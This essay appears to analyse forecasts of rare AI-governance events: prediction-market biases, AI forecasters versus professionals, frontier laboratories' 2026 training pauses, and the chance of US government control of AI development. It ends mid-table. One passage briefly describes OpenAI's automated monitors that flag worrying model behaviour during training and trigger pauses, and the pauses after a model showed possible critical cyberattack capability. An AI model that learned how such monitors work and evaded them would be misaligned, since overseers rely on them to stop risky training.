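| Chance of an outbreak before any warning | True warnings per 1,000 cases | False warnings per 1,000 cases | Chance of an outbreak after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (recent conflict) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% (long peace) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

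The system is equally good at recognising danger in both rows. A warning about the peaceful country still means only a 7% chance of conflict, because there are so many peaceful countries. This sevenfold increase may be enough to act on. Mueller and Rauh argue that prevention can save money even when it often fails, because wars cost so much. If a war costs 100 times as much as an attempt to prevent one, and one attempt in five works, acting on each 7% warning saves about 1.5 times what it costs.

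Forecasters of AI decisions can't copy this method directly, because there are only a few frontier laboratories and they have existed for only a few years. But the same arithmetic applies, so striking news might make a first-time decision seven times as likely and still leave it improbable.

### Why the prices of unlikely events mislead

Prediction market prices are often a poor guide at low probabilities, even though people risk their own money. Gamblers have long overpaid for horses with little chance of winning, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (2025), by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan, tests for this bias in over 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative on the whole and became more accurate as the deadline approached, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent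 contract that loses its buyers 60% on average pays out only about 2% of the time.

The 60% figure is an average over very many contracts, most of them on routine matters that resolve soon, and nobody knows whether it applies to political events that have never happened before. Cutting every low price by more than half would therefore be too simple. A trader who sold every low-priced contract would also lose heavily on the rare occasions when the event happened.

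Contracts on unlikely events can stay overpriced because correcting the price ties up money. Suppose the true chance of an event within three years is 1%, but the contract costs 5 cents. A trader who disagrees can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and expect to receive 99 cents on average, a return of 4.2% over three years, or about 1.4% a year. If government bonds pay 4% a year, the trader does better with bonds. The opposite contract would have to cost less than 88 cents to beat them, so the price of the unlikely event could rise to 12 cents before it was worth correcting. Buyers who overestimate the event's chance would still have to push the price that high, but other traders would have little reason to push it back down.

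In spring 2025, prices on Polymarket, another large prediction market, implied a chance of about 3% that Jesus Christ would return that year. Few traders can have believed this. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found a more general bias in a 2013 study of prediction markets. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to the deadline but too close to 50% for events far in the future. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which reduces the cost of tying up money in a contract, but this doesn't help if the trader could earn more elsewhere. The bias matters most for contracts with distant deadlines, such as the one on government control before 2030.

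Thin trading adds another source of error. When few people are offering to trade, one person with a few hundred dollars can move the price by several points, and the price may stay there for weeks. Trading volume isn't a reliable sign of a healthy market either. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years came from wash trading, in which people in effect trade with themselves.

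Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. They found that 93% of contracts on PredictIt, a small exchange with strict limits on stakes, predicted the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, which both handled far more money. The exchanges offered different contracts, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But prices for the same event also differed between exchanges, so at least one of those prices had to be wrong.

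Insiders can make a price more accurate, though sometimes too late to be useful. Shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket account bet about $32,000 that he would lose power. It made over $400,000, and the timing led many people to suspect inside knowledge. The amounts imply an average price of around 7 cents, so anyone reading the market then would have thought his removal unlikely. Ordinary traders who expect to lose to insiders may also stay away, which makes the market thinner.

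Some critics think that low prices respond too little to events. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a forum post, followed markets on American democracy from October 2025 to March 2026. Contracts that started at 5% or less moved by half a percentage point on average, while the five others moved by 9.4 points. One of those five moved by 29 points, and without it the average for the others was 3.75. This is weak evidence for the criticism. A price of 3% can't fall far, and although it can rise, the traders may have seen no reason to change their minds.

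### AI forecasters

Metaculus compares AI systems with professional human forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. The spring 2026 round scored 173 AI forecasters on 297 questions (Metaculus, 2026). To compare them with the professionals on each question, Metaculus takes the ratio of the two sides' probabilities for the actual outcome and multiplies its natural logarithm by 100. A 20-point lead for the professionals therefore means that they gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, on average, than the AI systems did.

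*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) put the professionals' lead over AI systems at 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.0 in the second. The lead then almost disappeared. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale, against 36 for the top professionals, and expected them to draw level. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported that a team of ten professionals led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the first two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

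These results don't separate first-time events from other questions. An AI system could match professionals overall by quickly finding base rates and recent news, but still be worse at judging a decision without precedent. It could also be better at this if it considers possibilities that people dismiss as absurd.

Bright Line Watch offers some evidence on institutional questions. It compared the Metaculus forecasts with those of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. The table shows four questions for 2025–2026 on which the forecasts differed sharply.

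| Event | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Had happened |
| Government department rewards a company after a donation | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Had happened |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Not established |
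| An official tells federal police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Not established |

Preseen and FutureSearch recognised the two events that the human forecasters had missed, and their evidence led Metaculus to resolve both questions. They also gave high probabilities in other cases where Bright Line Watch didn't think the evidence met the criteria. Their advantage came from searching the record and comparing it with the questions' wording, which would not have helped with an event that was still in the future.

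The forecasts for 2027–2028 avoid this complication, because none of those events could have happened yet. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was 0.88 across all 38 questions and 0.65 among the events that hadn't occurred in 2025–2026, so people and AI systems agreed less when there was no recent example to go on. Part of the drop may be because the second group contains fewer events that everyone considers very likely. These correlations also don't measure how accurate either set of forecasts is.

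The AI systems also faced the reference class problem. To estimate the chance that a leading opposition politician would be prosecuted, they could count such cases since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s or only those since the start of 2025. The two periods give very different estimates, and the systems' written explanations differed on which past cases were relevant.

Someone could measure how accurately AI systems and people forecast first-time events by labelling questions as new or familiar before anyone forecasts them, then scoring the new and familiar questions separately. This would take many questions. If 5% of first-time events happen, 200 questions about them will produce about ten occurrences, and the result would still depend heavily on the probabilities forecasters gave those ten.

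## How likely did a laboratory pause look, and what happened?

Published forecasts of a laboratory pause ranged from 0.1% to 40%. Differences in wording and deadlines explain part of that range, but news explains more of it, because the 40% forecast dates from October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training. Before summer 2026, forecasters had no AI pauses to count, but they could have looked at how scientists and companies had stopped other kinds of risky work.

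### Halts in other fields

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but the scientists worried that a bacterium carrying new genes for drug resistance, or genes from a cancer virus, might escape from a laboratory. Researchers appear to have complied, and in February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules.

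Two unpublished studies had shown how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments considered it. They resumed a year later.

The US government's halt to funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) is a mixed case. It began in October 2014, after a summer in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Those lapses didn't involve gain-of-function research, but they made officials less confident about riskier work.

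Companies have more often stopped after someone was hurt. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and within two days Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. The table lists three other company halts.

| Halt | What led to it | Intended length | Actual length |
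|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Fear of a future accident | Until a conference | 7 months |
| Experiments on more transmissible bird flu, 2012 | Fear of a future accident | 60 days | 12 months |
| Amazon's facial recognition for police, 2020 | Fear of misuse, during protests over policing | 1 year | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Lapses in federal laboratories | Until a new policy was ready | 38 months |
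| Uber's self-driving tests, 2018 | A pedestrian's death | None given | 9 months |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine trials, 2020 | A volunteer's illness | Until a safety review | 6 days in Britain, about 7 weeks in the US |
| Cruise's driverless cars, 2023 | A pedestrian's injury | None given | The driverless taxi service never returned |

This list can't be used to estimate a base rate, because every case on it ended in a halt. A fair count would include Tesla, which kept its Autopilot system in use after a driver died in 2016, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX kept flying for over four months after the first of two fatal crashes. It would also include failed calls for a halt. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists asked for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, but no formal one followed. The laboratories carried on after the open letter of March 2023.

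The cases are more useful for predicting what form a pause would take. Both research moratoria that began without an accident covered a whole field, so nobody who stopped fell behind a rival who didn't. Amazon is the only company in the table that acted alone and in advance, and selling facial recognition to police was a tiny part of its business. A forecaster who knew these cases in early 2026 could reasonably have expected the first laboratory pause to follow an incident and to stop only the work involved. It would have seemed much less likely that a laboratory would hold back its main product as a precaution while rivals carried on.

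The lengths of these pauses suggest that a stated end date is often closer to a minimum. The bird flu researchers' pause lasted six times as long as planned, and Amazon extended its one-year pause indefinitely. Those are only two cases, though, and the AstraZeneca trials show that a halt can end within days when a process for reviewing the problem already exists.

### The forecasts

The table lists each forecast by the wording of its question and gives the result under that question's terms. Manifold is a forecasting site where people bet with play money.

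| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size, for safety (Metaculus) | Before 2026 | 5% in October 2024, 2.5% in mid-2025, 0.1% near the deadline | No |
| The same question (Manifold) | Before 2026 | 12% in late 2024 | No |
| OpenAI voluntarily pauses research and development on capabilities (Manifold) | Before 2027 | 16% in late 2024 | Arguably yes |
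| xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses any training, development or research, for safety (Kalshi) | Before 2027 | 10% to 13% in June 2026 | Yes, on the wording |
| Anthropic pauses AI training (Polymarket) | End of October 2026 | 40% on 10 October 2026 | Apparently no |

The shrinking time before the deadline explains nearly all of the fall in the Metaculus forecast. The forecast was 5% with about 14 and a half months to go, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 4% a year. At that rate, the chance should have been 2.1% by mid-2025, when Metaculus showed 2.5%, and 0.1% with nine days left. Forecasters' confidence that the laboratories would carry on therefore seems to have changed little. No laboratory made the announcement before the deadline.

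Manifold copied that question as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and its traders had to predict how Metaculus would resolve the original. They put the probability at 12%, more than double the Metaculus figure at the time. The wording was identical, so the gap must come from the people or the method. Only about 57 traders took part, and betting on an unlikely event tied up their play money for over a year, a weakness shared with real-money betting.

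In an older Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether a laboratory would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Pausing one model was enough, but the reason had to be a capability. The question resolved no for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Forecasters also doubted that laboratories would agree to restraint together. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a joint commitment to constrain AI capabilities before 2026. The forecast was 10% in mid-2025 and 0.5% near the end.

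Kalshi's contract opened on 19 December 2024. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026) recorded a price of 10% on 3 June 2026, and Solflare showed 13% that month. Only $4 had been traded in the day before ClearMarket's reading, so one small order could explain the difference. With 212 days left, 10% equals about 17% over a full year, four times the yearly chance implied by the Metaculus forecasts. A higher figure makes sense because the contract's wording is much looser.

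24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price on 10 October, when 21 days remained. If the chance was the same each day, that price implied 2.4% a day for Anthropic alone. Kalshi's price in June had implied about 0.05% a day for four companies together, so the implied daily chance had grown nearly fiftyfold in four months.

### What the laboratories did

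After the Hugging Face break-in became known in July 2026, leading safety experts signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies had also signed it and had settled on the word "pacing". A company can pace its work without stopping it, so the statement was a sign of changing attitudes but did not itself pause any training.

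A much stronger signal came on 7 August. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had promised to pause at that level.

Eleven days later OpenAI announced its two-week pause and the hold on its largest run, citing the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as causes. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. That continuing increase may matter more to OpenAI than the two lost weeks.

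Early reports made the halt sound open-ended. On 20 August, Harrison Dupré (2026) called it indefinite in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* and quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI later wrote that it restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting its new safety requirements. A forecaster asked on 20 August whether the run would restart within ten days might well have said no.

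Anthropic's public position also changed quickly. On 19 August Axios reported the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the chance of a pause at Anthropic because of the first statement would have moved it in the wrong direction.

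On 12 September, laboratory leaders again spoke in favour of a slower pace. In an essay that month, Amodei set out three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. None of these steps required a laboratory to stop training. OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September.

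The last event was Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delay on 30 November and gave three reasons for still opposing a general stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it's possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

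Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and denied that an actual or suspected incident had caused it. This makes it the kind of precautionary, single-company halt that the older cases suggested was unlikely. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that smaller-scale research continued during the halt and that the company expected this research to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security and related safeguards, which may slow the company down for longer than the delay itself.

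Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, 11 days after the company was listed. Share prices move for many reasons, especially so soon after a listing, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But they evidently didn't regard it as a disaster, so future forecasts should give less weight to the common assumption that investors would punish a laboratory for holding back.

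### The events against the wordings

The next table compares each event with four of the questions. The Metaculus deadlines had passed by 2026, so the two Metaculus columns show whether each event would have counted under a later deadline.

| Event in 2026 | All runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | A model, because of a dangerous capability (Metaculus) | Any training or research (Kalshi) | Anthropic, by 31 October (Polymarket) |
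|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* statement, July | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's two-week halt, disclosed 18 August | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, until 28 August | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's pause of several weeks, disclosed around 1 September | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Apparently too early |
| Leaders' statements, 12 September | No | No | No | No |
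| OpenAI's second pause, late September | Unclear | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, 30 November | Probably not | No | Probably | Too late |

The hold on OpenAI's largest run comes closest to meeting the strict wording. The main evidence against counting it is that OpenAI later described pausing "certain frontier training" and holding back "certain larger" runs, which suggests that other large runs may have continued. Outsiders can't check, because laboratories don't publish lists of their runs.

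The answer to the question about dangerous capabilities depends on which of OpenAI's two causes led to the halt. The August announcement mentioned the evidence about Astra, but the later account describes the two-week halt as a response to the break-in, intended to harden the training infrastructure. Even if the break-in alone caused the halt, someone could argue that it revealed a dangerous capability. Two careful judges could therefore agree on the facts and still reach different answers.

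Kalshi's wording is far easier to apply, since OpenAI itself announced a pause. The question of which sources count could still cause trouble. Kalshi's full contract terms accept the laboratories' own releases, but the short rules shown to traders mention only *The New York Times*. Longterm Wiki had observed that this made the contract close to a bet on whether the newspaper would publish a particular kind of article. Other outlets described the August announcement differently. Fortune's headline described OpenAI as pausing training, Futurism's described it as halting training, and Help Net Security's, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, used neither verb.

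Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify as a pause because the run had not started. Kalshi's terms also cover "development", and work on the next model was presumably under way, so a reasonable judge would probably count it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post quoting the announcement, used the word "paused", which Amodei had avoided. If the essay had come out a month earlier, before Polymarket's deadline, traders would have had to argue about whether a delay counts as a pause.

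According to Rojas, the essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Holding back a finished model is a safety decision but not a pause in training, so it would count under Kalshi's wording only if "development" includes releasing a product to customers.

Some people don't think any of these events was the kind of pause that matters. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to make time for an international agreement, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. Amodei disagrees with him about whether such a halt is desirable, but by either man's standard it hasn't happened. A two-week halt at one laboratory doesn't disprove a 2025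 forecast that the laboratories would never stop developing AI.

### Were the low forecasts wrong?

The Metaculus forecasts were right for the question asked. No laboratory announced a pause of all its large runs before 2026, and the first public pause of any kind came seven and a half months after the deadline. The Brier score was 0.0025 for the 5% forecast and 0.0144 for Manifold's 12%. The outcome is weak evidence that 5% was the better forecast. A "no" had a 95% chance if the first forecast was right and an 88% chance if the second was, so someone who initially found them equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only 52% to 48%.

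The Kalshi price looks worse because the event occurred. A forecast of 13% scores 0.76, and one of 10% scores 0.81. A "yes" is also stronger evidence about a low forecast than a "no" is. Suppose somebody thought in June that 13% was three times as likely to be the right figure as 50%. The outcome was 0.5/0.13, or 3.8 times, as probable under the higher figure. Afterwards they should give the 13% view a 44% chance of having been right, down from 75%, which is a substantial change but leaves the two views about equally likely. The later pauses add little evidence, because they followed from the same run of incidents and the contract could pay out only once.

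There are better reasons than the outcome to think the price was too low. The contract was worded very loosely, so a short pause of one model at any of four companies would have counted. OpenAI had a written promise to keep, and its models were getting better at hacking. Anyone could have read the contract and the framework in June. Very few people were trading, so the price may have reflected the views of a few who hadn't looked closely.

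On the other hand, the contract had been open for almost 18 months without paying out. Companies also had an obvious way to avoid triggering it, which was to slow down quietly without calling it a pause. In June the public didn't yet know about the break-in at Hugging Face, which changed what the laboratories could risk saying.

New information explains much of the rest. Suppose a forecaster in June gave a 20% chance that OpenAI would find a model at or near the Critical level before 2027 and, if it did, a 60% chance that it would announce a pause of some training. Ignoring other routes to a pause, the total is 12%, in line with the market. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in Astra. The first probability was then close to 100%, so even if 12% was reasonable in June, the total should have risen to about 60% that day, without any change in the forecaster's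 view of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

The Polymarket price may have erred the other way. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a new pause in October, so the 40% forecast scores 0.16, while 10% would have scored 0.01. A simple count would also have given a lower forecast. Anthropic is known to have begun a pause in one of the roughly five three-week periods between 1 July and 10 October, which suggests a chance of around 20% for the next. Starting the count in July, when the incidents came to light, favours a higher figure. Traders may have had better reasons for their forecast, such as rumours that Anthropic was reconsidering its next training run, and misjudged only the timing.

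Five questions about closely related events are too few to test calibration. They support at most judgements about individual probabilities. The Metaculus forecasts look sound given their questions' strict wording, while Kalshi's June price looks somewhat low given its question's loose wording.

Questions with Kalshi's wording may no longer be worth asking. Forlini describes a new procedure at OpenAI, under which automated monitors alert staff to worrying behaviour during training. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. Each of these would be a pause in training a model for safety reasons, even if it lasted only an afternoon. The chance of at least one in a year is probably close to 100%, although the public might never hear of it. A useful question would need to set a minimum length and a minimum share of the laboratory's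 training, for example by asking about a halt of at least 30 days to the largest run at a named company.

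## How likely is it that a government takes control of AI development?

The main published forecasts put the chance of government control of AI development between 20% and 40%, but "control" is even harder to define than "pause". During 2026 the US government blacklisted an AI company as a military supplier, forced two models offline and reportedly asked laboratories to stop some research. None of these steps clearly meets the forecasts' wording. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much control a question requires before estimating how likely it is.

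### What American law allows

The table lists six degrees of control, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Degree of control | Main legal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders: a company must fill government orders before others | Title I of the Defense Production Act (1950) | It is unclear whether this could make a company train or alter a model |
| Export orders: a company needs permission to share a technology with foreigners, even inside the US | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Officials can block access but can't order a company to build anything |
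| Equity stakes | An agreement with the company, often tied to grants or loans | The company can refuse, and a small stake may carry no say in its decisions |
| Directed projects: officials decide what contractors build | Government contracts | Congress has to provide the money, and companies have to agree |
| Seizure of data centres or chips | Laws on plants that refuse military orders, and on communications networks in wartime | The conditions are narrow, and the owners can claim compensation |
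| Full ownership | Usually a new act of Congress | The Constitution requires compensation |

Officials can issue priority and export orders quickly because the laws already exist. Seizure is harder. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A law on military conscription still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, and the Communications Act gives the president wide powers over networks during a war or the threat of one. Courts would probably have to decide whether a data centre falls under either law.

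In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had decided in 1947 not to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. A president who seized an AI company without a law authorising it would risk having the seizure struck down too, though perhaps only after controlling the company for several weeks.

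### Why ownership may be unnecessary

Some researchers expect "soft nationalisation", in which a government gradually combines lesser powers over AI companies and rarely needs to own anything. They argue that American officials' aims, such as keeping advanced models away from China and having them available for defence, each require control over only some of a company's decisions, such as who may use a model or how the company protects its code. Ownership would be very expensive, would bring lawsuits and might lead the company's researchers to resign, and it would give officials little that they couldn't get in other ways. These researchers therefore expect officials to add one power at a time as their concerns grow, and to consider ownership only if the lesser powers fail.

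The cost of full ownership supports this argument, since buying a company worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as the US spends on defence in a year. Some laboratories also belong to much larger companies that use the same models throughout their products, so a government would find it hard to take over only the laboratory.

The main objection is that the argument treats AI as an ordinary strategic industry. A president who came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others might think taking control was worth a trillion dollars and some lawsuits. Defenders reply that politicians' views usually change more slowly than the technology, and that officials would try lesser powers in the meantime. Both sides could be right, since a government might reach that extreme situation slowly, after trying lesser powers, and still take control.

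A smaller intervention's effect on the probability of a takeover is hard to judge. An export order might make a takeover less likely because officials already have what they wanted, or more likely because it gets everyone used to the idea that the state can overrule a laboratory. A forecaster's estimate should go up or down depending on whether the order solved the officials' problem.

### American precedents

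American governments have taken over private businesses several times since 1917, for very different reasons and periods.

| Episode | What triggered it | What the government did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 | Wartime congestion | Ran them and paid the owners | 26 months |
| Factories, mines and shops, Second World War | Mostly strikes and defiance of labour rulings | Took possession, often keeping the managers | Mostly weeks or months |
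| Steel mills, April 1952 | A threatened strike during the Korean War | Took possession, keeping the managers | Almost 8 weeks |
| Conrail, 1976 | The bankruptcy of several railways | Formed a new company and owned most of it | 11 years |
| Airport screening, November 2001 | The attacks of 11 September | Replaced private screeners with federal employees | Permanent |
| Mortgage lenders, the insurer AIG and General Motors, 2008–09 | The financial crisis | Took legal control or majority stakes | About 4 years for AIG and General Motors, over 15 for the lenders |
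| Intel, August 2025 | Heavy losses and worries about the supply of chips | Took a stake of about 10%, with no board seat | No end date |

The base rate depends on which of these count. In the next table, each row counts as one episode in the 109 years from 1917 to 2025, and the hazard rate is assumed to be constant.

| Event | Episodes | Rate per year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
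| Any of the above | 7 | 6.4% | 17% |
| The government runs a business or owns most of it | 6 | 5.5% | 15% |
| The government takes majority ownership | 2 | 1.8% | 5% |
| The government takes ownership of a healthy American-owned company against its owners' wishes | 0 | 0% | 0%, or 2.7% by the continuous formula |

The words "American-owned" matter in the last row because the government confiscated healthy German-owned businesses in both world wars, including a chemical company that it seized in 1942 and kept until 1965.

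How a forecaster groups events matters as much as the definition. The Second World War counts as one episode, but the government seized dozens of businesses during it. Counting just 30 of those seizures separately would raise the number of episodes from 7 to 36, and the rate from 6.4% to 33% a year.

These rates cover the whole economy, not just the one industry the forecasts are about. If there is a 50% chance that the next business the government runs or owns will be an AI company, the 15% chance over three years falls to about 8%. To reach 20%, a forecaster would have to believe that such takeovers are now nearly three times as frequent as they have been since 1917. That is possible, given how much attention AI gets, but the forecaster would need to argue for it.

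The list also leaves out crises that didn't lead to a takeover. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, officials investigated the companies and tightened the rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to obtain ventilators without taking over the manufacturers. War, bankruptcy and a terrorist attack have led to takeovers, but no case on the list began because a company's technology had become too powerful.

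Nuclear energy is the closest precedent for a government takeover of AI development. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved the production and ownership of nuclear fuel for the government, and private companies couldn't own the fuel until 1964. But AI laboratories have powerful owners to compensate or fight in court, and the nuclear industry had none because the government had created it during the war.

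### Precedents abroad

Expropriation, in which a state takes private property, was once common in developing countries. Stephen Kobrin counted just over 500 acts of expropriation against foreign companies in 76 countries between 1960 and 1976, or about 0.4 a year per country. He also estimated that they affected fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms over the 17 years, or roughly 0.3% of firms a year. The rate per country is more than a hundred times the rate per firm because each country had many firms it could take, so a forecaster has to choose the rate that fits the question. Expropriations became rare in the 1980s, so an average across both periods would also be misleading.

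Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found in 2011 that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when oil prices were high and when few institutions could restrain the leader. By analogy, an AI laboratory becomes more tempting to nationalise as its models become more valuable, but American courts and Congress make this harder than it was for most governments in the study.

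Two recent European cases are more relevant to a rich democracy. In April 2025 the British parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct operations at British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its furnaces. That September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and suspended its order about seven weeks later. Both governments acted fast, and neither took ownership at that point. However, both companies were foreign-owned, unlike the leading American AI laboratories.

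China needs a separate estimate because its government already has much of the control covered by the American questions. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. A state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. No independent court or opposition party can block the leadership, so the American record provides very little evidence about such a system. Much of the leadership's influence over companies is also hidden from the public, so "will the state take control?" would be almost impossible to resolve. A forecaster could instead ask about a specific public step, such as the state taking a majority stake in the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

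### The 2025 workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the most careful published forecast, which came from a three-hour online workshop in 2025. The organisers invited 26 people from a list of 82, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were specialists in American AI policy with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and large AI companies.

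The method was a variant of Delphi that doesn't require participants to agree. After giving their first answers, they saw data on 35 past American innovations and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator. The organisers then averaged everyone's final probabilities.

For the main question, participants assumed that the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster would be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and could use the finished model as it wished.

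The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%. Participants also divided their estimates among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private laboratory builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
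| A private laboratory starts, and a government laboratory takes over and finishes | 4% |
| The government legally compels a private laboratory to build it | 3% |

The 4% for the fourth kind, which the workshop called "nationalisation", covers only a government takeover of an AI company between the start of the project and the end of training. A company taken over before the project began would count as a government laboratory. A takeover after training ended wouldn't count at all, though two participants thought it was more likely than one during development.

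The 3% estimate for compulsion also answers a narrow question. Two participants argued that the government wouldn't have to force companies to build what they were already trying to build. A government might still force a company to hand over a finished model or remove restrictions from it, but the question didn't cover either. Five participants thought that compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

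The 34% is also conditional on such a system arriving in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that is 60%, the chance that a government project builds it by then is 0.6 × 0.34, or about 20%.

Participants also gave 90% intervals, which averaged 11% to 61%. Each interval was supposed to contain the answer of an ideal superforecaster with all the available information. The width of these intervals suggests that participants thought better information could change the answer a lot.

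The historical data gave higher figures. Governments had led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, and 40% of technologies that spread across the economy, but only 23% of past AI developments. Weighting the five features equally in the organisers' statistical tool produced an estimate of 59%, with an interval of 21% to 88%.

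Participants had good reasons to give estimates well below 59%. All 35 innovations succeeded, so the data exclude government projects that failed or lost to private rivals. One participant noted that government-led projects had become less common since the Cold War. AI companies have a large lead over government laboratories in staff and computing power. Four participants said that such a system might arrive within a few years, before the government had organised a project.

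Eight of the 11 said the data had made them raise their estimates, but most changed them only a little. People's first answers explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones, which shows that three hours of discussion didn't resolve their disagreements. The statistic doesn't by itself show that their estimates barely changed, because it would be just as high if everyone had moved up by ten points.

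### Comparing the wordings

The workshop's 34% and the figures from forecasting sites come from different questions. Neither the Metaculus question nor the Kalshi contract requires the government to acquire a particular model, so a brief takeover of a small company could resolve either one yes. The workshop's question could resolve yes through a voluntary contract that most people wouldn't call a takeover.

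Two questions on the play-money site Manifold use other definitions. *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires the government to have "dominant" direct managerial authority, which need not be complete. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate answers for "soft" and "hard" nationalisation of each company.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast |
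|---|---|---|
| Control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 20% in autumn 2025, 23% in June 2026 |
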